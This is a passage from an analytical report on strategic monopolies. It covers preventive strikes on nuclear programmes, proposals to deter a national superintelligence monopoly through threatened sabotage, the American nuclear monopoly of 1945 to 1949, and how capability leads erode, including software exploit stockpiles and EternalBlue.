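
### When strikes happen and what they achieve

Peacetime strikes have delayed nuclear programmes only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because they often missed their targets or the attackers didn't know where the important facilities were. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi plants escaped because the United States didn't know they existed. Israel's peacetime raids had an advantage because Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their efforts in one place. France had supplied Osiraq, the reactor Israel bombed in Iraq, and refused to help Iraq's programme any further after the raid.

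The strikes that caused real delay came well before the target was close to a bomb. This makes early action attractive, but that is also when the evidence against a programme is weakest and an attack is hardest to justify. Osiraq, for example, was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection. But a government that waits for proof may find that the facilities have multiplied or moved underground.

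A Rising Powers Initiative analysis of armed conflict in general, not just raids on reactors, finds that the closer a state gets to having nuclear weapons, the more likely others are to attack it, especially over territory. The risk drops sharply once the state has the weapons, though not below the risk for states that never sought them. This roughly matches the worked example, in which B's motive is strongest just before the shift and disappears afterwards. The finding is compatible with the preference for bombing facilities early, because a state may think it is too late for a raid to stop the bomb but still want to settle a border dispute before its opponent has one.

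Few of these cases involve an attempt to prevent a monopoly. More often, a state that already had nuclear weapons, such as Israel, wanted to stop a rival from matching it. The Allied raids on the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944 are a closer match, because the plant made heavy water for the German nuclear programme and nobody yet had a bomb. But the Allies were already at war with Germany. In the 1967 crisis, Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility, before Israel became the region's only nuclear power, but it never carried out the plan.

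Attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons have been rarer still. Some American officials called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, but neither attack took place. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, but they landed far from it.

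### Deterring an AI monopoly by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider how states could deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a state that sees a rival making such an attempt to sabotage it, and they propose that states threaten this openly so that nobody tries. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to bombing data centres, the buildings that house a project's computers. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

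A threat to sabotage a rival's project resembles Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor more than nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower threatened to retaliate if attacked, but both could build as many weapons as they liked. A threat of sabotage has to stop a rival from building something it has not yet used against anyone.

Critics soon questioned whether it could, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in an essay that the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists his essay and a commentary by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr among the competing views on whether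 cyberattacks would be enough.

One condition is that states can tell when a rival has gone too far. The *Triple Risk* paper points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. If states treated ordinary commercial development as a bid for monopoly, they would constantly have a reason to attack, but if they waited for unmistakable evidence, they might have no time left to act.

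The sabotage also has to do enough damage to make the attempt pointless. In the worked example, a successful monopoly would shift 2.7 of today's value from B to A. If sabotage stopped the project half the time and did A no other harm, A could still expect to gain 1.35 by trying, so it would go ahead if the project cost less than that. A saboteur could threaten more harm, but A would then have more reason to retaliate, which would make the threat less believable.

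Debs and Monteiro's result also supports part of the proposal. If both countries could see each other's projects clearly and stop them easily, neither would gain much by starting one, and they might never have to carry out their threats. Sabotage might also do much less harm than war, so states could threaten it more believably. The proposal is therefore most convincing if states can agree on ways to monitor each other's projects, because spying alone might leave them uncertain, as it did with Iraq.

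### Would governments go to war over AI?

If governments came to believe that the first country with much more capable AI could dominate the rest for good, they would face a situation like the one in the fourth row of the table. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the belief that makes winning attractive to one state gives its rivals a motive for preventive war. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the main dangers of racing to build AI that matches the best human experts at every mental task. They consider it particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before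 one state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems.

These arguments apply even if AI would not actually be decisive. Patell and Guest point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a foreign government might take extreme preventive action against the United States merely because it perceived American AI as a severe enough threat. They also report that researchers disagree enormously about how likely this is. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the highest estimates, while Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, in a 2025 working paper on preventive attack, are among the most sceptical.

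The best reason to doubt that rivals would attack early is that the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The *Triple Risk* paper calls it hard to imagine either of them starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. An attack might also fail, and leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. This last reason looks weaker than the others, since the paper quotes President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

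In the last row of the table, a loss of 4 from war is enough to remove B's reason to fight, and a nuclear war would cause a far larger loss. But a limited strike would only risk a nuclear war, so a government considering one would weigh that loss by its probability. Suppose a strike was certain to prevent a shift that would otherwise leave B with nothing. The strike would preserve the 4 that B could expect next year, which is worth 3.6 today. If B would lose 40 in a nuclear war, a one-in-twenty chance of starting one is an expected loss of 2, so B would gain by striking. At one in ten, the expected loss is 4 and B would not gain. The *Triple Risk* paper notes that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and suggests that states might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

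According to the paper, rivals would be most likely to attack if one country's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. In Powell's terms, power would shift so far and so quickly that the leader would have little opportunity to prevent an attack by offering concessions. If the lead grew more slowly, rivals would have time to bargain and perhaps to catch up. A war might also begin over something else, such as Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips and China claims it, so fear of losing an AI race could make a crisis there harder to contain.

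According to Patell and Guest, a rival might hold back if it is unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to obtain one, or whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. Uncertainty could also make an attack more likely, because a foreign government may not distinguish between an American company's lead and the American government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers regularly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as part of American state power. A company could therefore provoke fears of a national monopoly even if its government had no control over what it built.

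## What did the United States gain from being the only nuclear power?

Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union had seen it destroy two Japanese cities, and the two countries were soon in open dispute over the future of Europe, yet Stalin conceded little. This suggests that sole possession of a powerful weapon does not reliably let its holder dictate terms. The Americans seem to have gained most from the bomb as a cheap way to defend what they already had.

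### A small arsenal

For most of the monopoly there were very few bombs, according to figures that the American government later declassified.

| Year | American bombs | War plans and events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Atomic bombing of Japan; Stalin orders a crash programme |
| 1946 | 9 | Pincher, the first plan for war with the Soviet Union |
| 1947 | 13 | Broiler, a plan for smaller American forces |
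| 1948 | 50 | Crankshaft, a revised plan; Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | Harmon report on bombing 70 Soviet cities; first Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | Korean War begins |

The bombs were also hard to use. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) describes the 50 bombs of 1948 as unassembled five-ton devices, each of which took 39 men more than two days to put together. Only about 30 B-29 bombers, all from one group in New Mexico, could carry them. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) also stresses the shortage of weapons and aircraft, and adds that Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped the bombs, had no clear doctrine for doing so.

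Secrecy hid this weakness from Americans as well as foreigners. President Truman learned the size of the stockpile only in April 1947, and it shocked him. Soviet leaders may have known more than many American generals. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project who spied for Moscow, had told them how fast the United States was producing uranium and plutonium, so they could estimate how many bombs it could make.

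### What the bomb contributed to each crisis

The bomb's first diplomatic test came in London in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met to discuss the peace. American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviets readier to compromise, but the Soviets took a harder line. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin feared the Americans would use the bomb to pressure him and that seeming weak would invite more pressure. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". His fear illustrates Schelling's point that a threat works badly if the target doubts that giving in will end the demands.

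Soviet troops who had occupied northern Iran during the war stayed past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946. The United States protested and backed Iran's complaint to the United Nations. Moscow announced later that month that the troops would leave, and in early April Iran's government agreed to a joint Soviet-Iranian oil company, which Iran's parliament rejected the following year. Truman claimed years later that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one, and Holloway writes that Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. Stalin may have had the bomb in mind, but the publicity and the prospect of oil could explain the withdrawal on their own.

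The monopoly's role is easier to see in Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the city's western sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Americans and British supplied them by air, and in July Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a hint that he might use nuclear weapons to protect his allies there. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy during these years, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having shot down the supply planes.

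American officials concluded that their atomic diplomacy had worked and might work again. That is hard to verify, because the Berlin airlift gave Stalin another good reason to end the blockade. It had defeated the blockade's purpose, and he could have stopped the flights only by firing first and risking a war he had many reasons besides the bomb to avoid. The crisis does show that a nuclear monopoly doesn't always stop a rival from putting severe pressure on an exposed position, though it may have limited how far Stalin was willing to go.

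Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. A leader who fears war can still refuse any demand that he thinks his opponent won't fight over. Holloway thinks the bomb made US-Soviet relations more tense than they would otherwise have been.

The Americans gained more within their own sphere of influence. The bomb gave them the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did formally in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, and let them do so cheaply. *An Entirely New War*, a chapter on how the Korean War changed American strategy, describes the United States in 1950 as still limiting its military spending and relying on a small nuclear arsenal to deter attacks on Western Europe and Japan. On that evidence, the monopoly allowed the United States to keep a smaller army but did not enlarge its sphere of influence.

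### Why the Americans neither struck nor dictated terms

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that American planners treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of the strategic bombing they had just carried out against Germany and Japan, and did not think it would win a war by itself. The Pincher plan of 1946 called for a quick atomic offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India against the industries that supplied the Soviet army. Its drafters hoped this might make an invasion of the Soviet Union unnecessary, but they still planned for the United States to mobilise for one.

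The 1949 Harmon report estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. The attacks would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it by confirming Soviet propaganda about the United States. The report still valued the attack because nothing else could do serious damage as quickly.

Offtackle, the emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in December 1949, assumed that bombing could not stop Soviet offensives in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Under the plan, the Western allies would lose most of continental Europe, try to hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945. Holloway finds that Soviet planners expected much the same war in 1950, in which an American atomic offensive would fail to defeat the Soviet Union while its army pushed the Western powers out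 of Europe.

Fearon's bargaining model helps to explain the stalemate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monopoly gave the United States an 80% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100. Each side would suffer losses worth 40, which for the United States would come from losing and recapturing Western Europe. The United States could expect 80 − 40 = 40 from fighting, so if it already had half the prize, worth 50, it would lose by starting a war. The Soviet Union could expect 20 − 40 = −20, so it had even less reason to start one. A large advantage can therefore protect its holder from attack without making it worthwhile to attack anyone else. The Soviet Union could not destroy American cities from the air, but its army could threaten America's allies, which gave Moscow some of the power to hurt that it otherwise lacked.

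American aims were also limited. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that the United States had in effect accepted a divided Europe by the Potsdam Conference of July 1945. The Americans would have been glad to see Eastern Europe free, but they did not intend to risk war over it. To dictate terms there, they would have had to threaten tens of millions of people over something they had already decided not to fight for, and Stalin had reason to doubt such a threat.

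There were also moral and political objections to attacking first. Truman defended his decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki but, according to Holloway, did not want to use the bomb again. Many Americans believed that their country should never strike first. It is hard to measure how much these objections restrained American leaders, because the military case for an attack was so weak that they seldom had to choose between their principles and a promising plan. They did prepare to use the bomb if another country started a war. In September 1948 Truman endorsed a policy paper that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly.

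### The case for preventive war

A holder that expects to lose its monopoly has a motive to attack first. Several senior officers made this argument, mostly in private. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped assess the bombing of Germany and Japan, wrote a classified memorandum urging a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, lectured that bombers would always get through and that the only real defence was to destroy the enemy's capacity to build them.

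Anderson had already given a legal-sounding justification in his report on the air campaign against Japan. He argued that a country commits an act of war when it builds a force for another's eventual destruction, so destroying that force is defence rather than aggression. By that standard, the Soviet Union could also have treated Strategic Air Command as grounds for war.

The idea reached the president. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific, recommended that the United States be ready to take "offensive measures" before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider this change. When they forwarded the report, they bracketed the relevant paragraphs and told him that the choice was political. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, explained in his covering letter that the proposal would redefine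 aggression in law and oblige the president to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* names two civilians, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, among those who voiced the same logic during the monopoly. In April 1948 Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany. This was closer to blackmail than to preventive war, since he hoped the threat would be enough, but he too wanted to act before the Soviets had a bomb.

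Governments refused to make preventive war official policy, and Truman later dismissed the argument for it in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned him. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. *Project Solarium III*, a newsletter article by johnw about Eisenhower's later strategy review, quotes Eisenhower as saying in 1950, before he became president, that "there is no such thing as a preventive war".

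Matthews and Anderson called for preventive war a year after the monopoly had ended, when it was too late to keep it. Washington's expectations help explain the timing. In the models of Fearon and Powell, the temptation to attack is greatest just before power shifts. During the monopoly, most Americans thought they had more time, and the Soviet test came several years before the CIA had thought it probable. After the test, Americans could see a second and worse shift coming, when Soviet bombers would be able to devastate their cities.

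Historians still disagree about how seriously to take the idea of striking first. Gentile thinks that later talk of deterrence has obscured how much planners of the 1940s thought about winning a war, perhaps by striking first. Trachtenberg also thinks the impulse was strong, but several reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012), a discussion of one of his books, think he overstates it. The record supports a middle position. The idea was respectable enough for the Joint Chiefs to send to the president, but nobody with the authority to order an attack did so.

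### A wasting asset

The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly but left the United States far ahead. Espionage had helped speed up the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second and third until November and December. By 1954 the Americans had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and the Soviets perhaps 150, a larger lead in absolute numbers than the United States had ever had during the monopoly. Many in Washington thought the United States had to use this advantage or lose it. Trachtenberg's long study of these years, *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), takes its title from this view of American superiority as an asset that would be worth less every year.

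Truman asked for a study of what the Soviet test meant. The result was NSC 68, a strategy paper that Paul Nitze of the State Department drafted and submitted in April 1950. By Holloway's account, it warned that Moscow would be capable of a surprise atomic strike on American territory within four or five years, and it called for a rapid military build-up. NSC 68 also calls for rolling back Soviet power through a "policy of calculated and gradual coercion", so Trachtenberg thinks most accounts are wrong to treat it as a plan to contain that power within its existing borders. It aimed for military superiority so great that the Soviets would retreat without a shot being fired.

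The United States did not rush to use its nuclear advantage, though it had reason to act before the advantage faded. Trachtenberg argues that it waited because it had let its other forces run down so far that it needed two years to rebuild them. Serious rearmament began only in late 1950, after the Korean War had started. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, might have used the new strength to press the Soviets hard, but by the time the military balance had shifted, Truman was about to leave office. The delay is further evidence that the monopoly was of little use for coercion, since even officials who wanted to coerce Moscow thought they needed much more than a lead in atomic bombs.

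Korea tested the American nuclear lead harder than Berlin had. Haynes and Klehr argue that Stalin grew bolder as the American monopoly neared its end, and his approval in early 1950 of the North Korean invasion could support that view. Holloway doubts it, because Stalin cannot have thought that two or three bombs had changed the nuclear balance much, and the communist victory in China seems to have mattered more to him. The Soviet bomb had a clearer effect on the Chinese, who argued among themselves in autumn 1950 about whether to enter the war. Opponents feared an American atomic attack, and supporters replied that China's alliance with a nuclear Soviet Union would prevent one. On this evidence, the Soviet bomb did weaken a restraint on China, the Soviet Union's ally.

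The United States did not use the bomb even after China intervened in the Korean War. American officials repeatedly studied using it but found few good targets in Korea. Bombing bases in Manchuria or Chinese cities would have widened the war, and the NATO allies were strongly opposed. When Truman seemed to suggest in November 1950 that he might leave the decision to his commander in the field, the British prime minister flew to Washington for reassurance. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, was more willing to consider using atomic weapons, and his administration hinted that it would. He later credited this threat with bringing about the armistice of July 1953, but Holloway cites evidence from Soviet archives that Stalin's death in March was the decisive event.

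Eisenhower's administration also dropped the idea of rollback. In 1953 Eisenhower wanted to keep the option of using force against Soviet bloc territory, but he accepted a strategy that no longer aimed to push Soviet power back. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed an aggressive policy, and by the end of 1954 the United States had settled for an essentially defensive one. Nitze had already complained that the country was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone at a distance.

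The hydrogen bomb had meanwhile made superior numbers less useful. The American test of November 1952 had a yield of 10 megatons, hundreds of times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviets tested an intermediate design in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Churchill, prime minister again, wrote to Eisenhower in March 1954 that four or five such weapons would kill several million people in London. If a country could expect a handful of them to get through, it gained little from having ten times as many as its opponent. The "wasting" was therefore gradual. The Americans kept their numerical lead for years after 1949, but every Soviet bomb that could reach a Western city made the lead less valuable as a threat.

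### Do nuclear states get their way more often?

Political scientists have also looked beyond this case, using statistics to study larger sets of cases. Two articles in the same issue of the journal *International Organization* reached seemingly opposite results.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied compellence, which is the use of threats to make an opponent change what it is doing, whereas deterrence aims to stop it from acting. They collected more than 200 compellent military threats made from 1918 to 2001 and found that targets were no more likely to comply when the threat came from a nuclear state. They think such threats work when the state making them can seize what it wants or can punish the target with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both.

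Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 pairings of states in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons. He found that the side with more weapons was more likely to prevail. In his theory, each side in a crisis raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way, and the side that expects to suffer less in such a war can bear more risk.

Kroenig counts a state as winning a crisis if it successfully defends its position, even if it never demanded a change, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Berlin in 1948 could therefore be a success for American deterrence without being evidence that the United States could have driven the Soviets out of eastern Germany. Kroenig's result also does not apply directly to a monopoly, because he leaves out crises in which only one side had the bomb. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins,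 Huff and Strezhnev also question his explanation, emphasising whether an arsenal could survive an attack rather than its size.

An earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) is closer to the American case. In 36 crises involving at least one nuclear state, they found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons, but that this advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them. If that is right, the bomb's value in a crisis depends largely on the opponent not having one. But in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a draft review of this dispute, Downes and Glaser (2024) point out that nuclear weapons had no bearing on most of the crises in these datasets, since a nuclear power can win a dispute over a border or a hostage because it is rich and has a large navy.

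Selection is another problem, because a target that fears the bomb may give in before anyone makes a recorded threat. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons threatens 100 opponents and 40 comply. A nuclear state faces 100 similar opponents, of whom 30 yield in advance. It threatens the other 70, who are more stubborn, and 14 comply. Its recorded success rate is 20%, compared with 40% for the other state, although it got its way 44 times rather than 40. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection and found that it did not explain their result, but concessions made before any threat are hard to count.

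Downes and Glaser consider only demands that came with an actual nuclear threat. They find ten since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both sides got something. They think nuclear superiority helps most when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan, because the target did not take the bomb into account when it chose to fight. A target that knows about the bomb and enters a crisis anyway has usually decided that it can bear the risk. Stalin was in that position after Hiroshima, so by this account the monopoly should have given the Americans little extra leverage over him. But with only ten threats, reclassifying one or two disputed cases could change the success rate considerably. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald add, in *How to Think About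 Nuclear Crises* (2019), that nuclear crises follow different logics, which is why the findings are so sensitive to the choice of cases.

In *Tempting Fate* (2019), Paul Avey asks why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. He thinks they look for disputes in which using the bomb would do the nuclear state more harm than good, rather than simply assuming that nobody will ever use it. They then try to keep matters that way by limiting their aims, finding powerful friends or appealing to international norms against nuclear use. His cases include China, Egypt, Iraq and the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1948. He concludes that weak states can do this more easily than strong ones, because they pose less of a threat to a nuclear opponent's vital interests. China could fight American troops in Korea without endangering the United States itself. A Soviet invasion of Western Europe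 would have given Truman a much better reason to use the bomb, and Stalin limited his challenge to a blockade of West Berlin.

### How far the American case reaches

The monopoly of 1945 to 1949 disproves the claim that a sole holder will inevitably attack or dictate terms. It is much weaker evidence that a monopoly is safe, because the United States was largely content with its share of the world, feared a land war in Europe, and had few bombs until near the end of the period. The depression and fascist takeover that Theodore Hall dreaded never came, so nobody learned what such a government would have done with the same weapons. It is also unknown what Truman would have demanded if he had had 1,700 bombs in 1946.

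The bomb was also an unusually poor tool for coercion. Using it meant killing huge numbers of people in full view of the world, and even then its holder could not occupy disputed territory with it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for the failure of nuclear blackmail depends on these features. A capability that let its holder take what it wanted, or punish a rival secretly and with few repercussions, would meet the conditions under which they expect coercion to work.

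## How long does sole possession last, and what ends it?

The bargaining power from a monopoly lasts only as long as the holder's lead. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 every year, and A gets 80 with the monopoly and 50 without it. A four-year lead would bring A an extra 120, and a six-month lead only 15. A short lead can still matter a great deal if A uses it to win a lasting victory.

A rival may develop a capability itself, copy it or steal it. It may also get the capability because an insider or a thief publishes it, or because the holder sells it. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter, which American pilots faced over Korea a few years later. A countermeasure can also make a capability worthless before anyone else acquires it. The Soviet Union partly achieved this after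 it learned that the United States was tracking its submarines.

### Money, organisation and know-how

A rival that knows a capability works may still be unable to afford it or use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a major military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Cost matters less if civilian industry is already paying to develop the underlying technology. Reorganising is easier for forces that spend heavily on experiments, define their job broadly and have not had decades to settle into habits.

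Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. By 1942 everyone could see what they could do, yet very few navies have run large carriers well, because a navy needs years of practice as well as the ships. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to change how it recruits and fights. Horowitz finds that newer groups adopted it while established ones, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not.

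The theory also predicts which states gain. An expensive innovation that needs little reorganisation spreads mainly to states that are already rich, which tends to preserve the status quo. An innovation that needs a lot of reorganisation gives its first user a longer lead, and may let a newcomer overtake an established power whose forces can't adapt.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli put more weight on how hard the capability is to build. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compare Germany's imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. In the 1900s, a country with good shipyards and gun makers could build a modern battleship soon after seeing one. A modern fighter has far more parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge of how to make them work together exists only in the experience of people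 who have done it. The Gillis count about 1,000 lines of software in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 and 1.7 million in the F-22. Chinese hackers stole a lot of American design data, but China's engineers still struggled to build a good enough engine for their own stealth fighter, the J-20.

| Capability | First holder | First rival to match it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship armed mainly with heavy guns | Britain, HMS *Dreadnought*, December 1906 | Germany, SMS *Nassau*, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
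| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Artificial satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, F-117, 1983 | China, J-20, 2017 | About 34 years |

These figures depend on what counts as a match. *Nassau* still had piston engines, while *Dreadnought* had turbines, and the J-20 is a very different aircraft from the F-117. The figures also depend on how advanced the rival already was. The United States followed the first Soviet satellite within four months because it already had a rocket that could launch one.

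*Dreadnought* also shows how a country can destroy its own lead by building a better weapon. Britain had far more battleships than Germany, but the new ship made them all look obsolete, so Germany had a much smaller gap to close in the new type. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the ship through, thought other navies would soon build something similar anyway. The United States had already authorised two such ships before Britain began building *Dreadnought*.

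### What spying did for the Soviet bomb

In August 1945, the bombing of Hiroshima showed Soviet scientists that an atomic bomb was possible. That same month, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history that identified which methods of producing bomb material had worked. The report left out implosion, but Soviet spies supplied that information. Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June, and Theodore Hall's material gave them a second source to check it against.

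The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, had reason to avoid risks, since a failed test could have been dangerous for everyone involved. His scientists had also designed a lighter bomb, about twice as powerful, which they tested in 1951. Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. If so, espionage shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four.

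A shortage of uranium, which spies could not supply, held the project back. In 1945 a Soviet team searching defeated Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Yuli Khariton, a physicist on the team, later recalled Kurchatov telling him that the find had saved about a year. On these estimates, the find saved perhaps half as much time as all the espionage.

Espionage contributed much less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for one, but they would not have worked. American physicists found the successful design in 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison, and most historians think Soviet physicists reached it independently in 1954. The Soviet Union still matched this weapon faster than it had matched the atomic bomb, because it already had the reactors, materials and experienced people.

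General Leslie Groves badly misjudged the American lead. He thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years, largely because he believed they could not get enough good uranium, while many of the scientists expected three to five. The Americans did find out quickly that their monopoly had ended, because one of their aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days.

### Secret software flaws

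The holder of a secret software flaw gets no signal when someone else finds the same flaw. The second finder can use it quietly for years while the first keeps planning as if it had a monopoly.

American intelligence agencies have dealt with this risk by asking whether "nobody but us" (NOBUS) could find or use a flaw. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does America's electronic spying, explained the idea to the Washington Post in 2013. His example was a weakness that an attacker could exploit only with "four acres of Cray computers in the basement". An agency that leaves such a flaw unrepaired exposes its own country to attack only if it has misjudged who else can find or use it.

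In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several US government agencies consider whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) explain in *Taking Stock* that an important factor is how likely someone else is to find the flaw and use it against Americans. For a long time there was little evidence about this, and two studies published in 2017 gave rather different answers.

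In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed data on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

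Even a low annual rate of rediscovery can be a serious problem for someone with a large stockpile. If others have a 5.7% chance of finding each flaw within a year, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that they find at least one of 12 flaws is 1 − 0.943<sup>12</sup>, or about 50%. Ablon and Bogart also found no characteristic that predicted which flaws would last, though they had too few cases to rule one out. This makes it harder to be confident that nobody else will find a particular flaw.

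A flaw can also disappear unnoticed when programmers rewrite the code that contains it, and the exploit then works only on older versions. Exploits that the group bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a holder that wants a long monopoly may do better to find flaws itself. Once the group had found a usable flaw, it typically built a working exploit in 22 days.

Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software and found that 12.7% of them had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome web browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in these two products came within a month of the first report. These figures come from a corrected version of the study, which removed reports that Google's own testing software had duplicated.

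The two studies' figures may differ mostly because they counted different things. Herr's team looked at flaws that people had reported to get them fixed, often in products that many researchers were searching at once. The exploit makers in RAND's study were looking for flaws they could keep, and probably searched in different places with different methods. RAND's figure may therefore be closer to an intelligence agency's experience. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that it measures how often flaws become public, whereas critics of stockpiling worry more about rival agencies finding them in secret. The figure could miss those discoveries, because a rival that wants to use a flaw has no reason to report it.

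### EternalBlue

The NSA lost one of its most valuable exploits, EternalBlue, to theft. The exploit relied on a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files between computers, and according to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

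Many organisations had still not installed the repair on 12 May, when attackers released WannaCry. The program used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. The attackers had not needed to discover the flaw or write the exploit, which only the United States had once possessed. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

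For some related tools, the monopoly had ended earlier. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group widely linked to China had begun using versions of tools attributed to the NSA by March 2016. That was more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the originals. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tools after seeing them used in an attack on the group's own computers. If so, the NSA lost its monopoly on these tools by using them, which can happen with a software exploit but not with a bomb.

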